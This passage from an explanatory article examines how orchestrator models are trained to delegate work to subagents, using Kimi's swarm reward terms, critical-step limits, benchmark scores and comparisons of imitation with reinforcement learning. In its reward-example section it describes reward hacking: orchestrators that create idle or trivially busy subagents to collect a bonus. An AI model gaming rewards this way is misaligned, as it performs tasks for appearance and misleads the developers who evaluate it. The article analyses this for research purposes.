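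The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, the second rewards it for the share of assignments they finish, and the last, r<sub>perf</sub>, measures how well the system did the task. The weights on the first two terms, λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>, fall to zero during training, so only r<sub>perf</sub> counts by the end.

An example with invented numbers shows what the two extra terms are for. Suppose r<sub>parallel</sub> is the number of subagents divided by ten, capped at 1, and the weights start at 0.3 and 0.2.

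| What the orchestrator does | Result only | Result and creation bonus | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does everything itself | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Divides the museums clumsily among five subagents, and three finish | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Divides the museums well among five subagents, and all finish | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Gives ten subagents assignments they can't finish, then does everything itself | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
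| Gives ten subagents trivial assignments that all finish, then does everything itself | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

If training rewards only the result, dividing the task well is the best choice. But early in training the orchestrator divides tasks badly and scores 0.50, compared with 0.70 when it works alone. Training then makes it delegate less and less before it can learn to delegate well. The Kimi Team calls this serial collapse.

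A bonus for creating subagents is meant to prevent that, but it also rewards creating subagents that achieve nothing. In the third column, the orchestrator gets the highest reward by creating ten subagents and ignoring them. The team calls this spurious parallelism and describes it as reward hacking. With the finishing term added, ten abandoned subagents bring a lower reward than five useful ones, and even a clumsy division of the task brings a higher reward than working alone.

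The last row shows a problem that the finishing term does not fix. The term rewards any finished assignment, needed or not, so ten subagents that each add two and two would receive the full bonus. In this example, a good division scores higher than the trivial one once the weights fall below two thirds of their starting values. An orchestrator that has settled on trivial assignments by then might seldom try anything else.

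### Counting the longest branch

The Kimi Team has another safeguard, which is a limit on what it calls critical steps. It divides a run into stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, and any subagents it starts work side by side, so the stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent. If S<sub>main</sub><sup>(t)</sup> is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, and S<sub>sub,i</sub><sup>(t)</sup> the number that subagent i takes, then

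$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_{t}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big).$$

Suppose looking up each museum takes three steps and assigning the work takes one. The following counts exclude the final answer.

| How the orchestrator finds the 20 dates | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60 | 60 |
| Five subagents with four museums each | 13 | 61 |
| Five subagents, one with 16 museums and four with one each | 49 | 61 |
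| Ten subagents, with two doing the same work for each group of four museums | 13 | 121 |
| Ten trivial assignments of one step each, then alone | 62 | 70 plus the assigning step |

With a limit of 30 critical steps, an orchestrator that hands out trivial assignments and then works alone runs out of steps before it has all the dates. Its result gets worse, so it gains much less from delegating this way. The limit also favours an even division of the work over a lopsided one. However, it does not penalize duplicated work, because two subagents that look up the same four museums in parallel use twice the computation of one but no more critical steps.

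The training tasks also encouraged parallel delegation. The Kimi Team wrote tasks that one agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources or reading a large set of documents. The team never instructed the orchestrator to work in parallel, but its accuracy and the number of subagents working at once both rose during training.

### Scores and time saved

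These are the developer's own scores for the swarm and for the same model working as a single agent. BrowseComp tests whether a system can find facts that are hard to find on the web. WideSearch tests whether it can collect large sets of facts, and the score combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of all correct items that the system found. Moonshot wrote the third test itself.

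| Test | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The gain of nearly 18 points on BrowseComp overstates the value of delegating. In that comparison, the single agent automatically failed a task if it filled its context window. When the Kimi Team let it discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9, 3.5 points below the swarm. The BrowseComp scores also come from one run each. The gain was almost as large on the in-house tasks, but Moonshot designed those to reward parallel work.

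On WideSearch, the swarm was 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent, and the speedup grew with the target score. A faster run doesn't necessarily use less computation, though. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps, but each subagent could take up to 100.

The scores don't separate the effect of the training from the effect of having subagents at all. Separating them would require testing the model from before this training with the same two delegation tools. The scores also don't show what each term in the reward contributed.

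Kimi announced limits of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls for the model. Chenchen Zhang's survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that the next version, K2.6, raised them to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Zhang calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator but treats these numbers as company claims that nobody has independently reproduced.

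### What each signal can teach

In the shop example, a demonstrator might always send one letter per call. Sending ten at a time would need 40 calls instead of 400, and a capable helper might answer just as accurately. If no record contains a call with ten letters, copying gives the learner no reason to try one. A reward that accounts for time or cost can favour the larger batches once the learner happens to try them.

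Training on reward can also teach an orchestrator to divide a task in a way that suits its subagents. A strong subagent might handle fifty letters at once and a weak one only five, so an orchestrator trained with the weak one will get better results from small batches. With imitation, whoever collects the demonstrations has to arrange this match, as Zhang and colleagues did by sending the demonstrator's calls to Qwen3-8B.

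Imitation can also pass on mistakes that nobody has noticed. The learner would have copied `FINAL(late)` if the researchers hadn't spotted the pattern and written a program to correct it. Under a reward for right answers, the same mistake scores zero the first time the learner makes it. But the learner copying Qwen3-Coder received no bonus for creating subagents, so it had no reason to create them merely to collect one.

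Imitating demonstrations is more useful early in training, as Shin and colleagues found with strings of letters. Moonshot needed an extra reward term to keep its orchestrator delegating until it got better at it. A few hundred good demonstrations might have done the same without rewarding the use of subagents in itself, but the orchestrator's first attempts would have followed someone else's way of dividing work.

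Learning when to stop may be another strength of copying demonstrations. Zhang's survey splits an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to create a subagent, which one to use, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. None of the methods it had collected by May 2026 explicitly trained the stopping decision by reinforcement learning. A complete record of a task includes that decision, because it ends with the demonstrator handing in an answer.

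### Looking for a direct comparison

Moonshot's Kimi model and the small RLM differ in size, tasks, helpers and computing budget, so their scores can't show which training signal is better. The Kimi model also learned from more than reward, since its training included supervised learning on answers that earlier Kimi models and in-house expert models had generated, partly to teach it precise tool use.

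No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 trains the same model on the same delegation task with imitation and reward separately. *Recursive Language Models* uses both signals, but on different models and tasks. Besides training Qwen3-8B by imitation, the paper reports rewarding a model with 4 billion parameters for finding repeated passages in a long text. The model was trained on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two passages to find, and it improved on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens with eight. The reward included no bonus for delegating. Code can do much of this search without calling another model, so the improvement may not have come from better delegation.

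*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to comparing imitation with training on reward. It used a supervisor trained on reward to direct several subagents, and the researchers compared subagents that only followed instructions with subagents also trained by imitation. At three model sizes, imitation changed final-answer accuracy by 0, +1.8 and −0.9 percentage points, and it slightly improved the accuracy of the evidence. Because the supervisor was trained on reward in every case, the experiment measures the effect of training the subagents by imitation but doesn't show how well a supervisor trained that way would have done.

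Other developers train models by imitation first and then with reward. In *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learns to copy a teacher's list of subtasks, given an instruction and a picture of the first web page. A second model learns to carry out the subtasks, and both then undergo reinforcement learning. *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026) trains small models to choose which agent should receive a question, first by copying recorded choices and then with a reward for the quality of what the chosen agent retrieves. The paper justifies this order by citing an earlier study in which imitation followed by reward did better than either alone, but that study was about reasoning rather than delegation.

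A fair test would train the same starting model with each training signal, using the same helpers and tasks, and count calls to helpers as well as correct answers. If the test counted only correct answers, an orchestrator that made 400 calls when 40 were enough could score as well as one that had learned to divide the work well.
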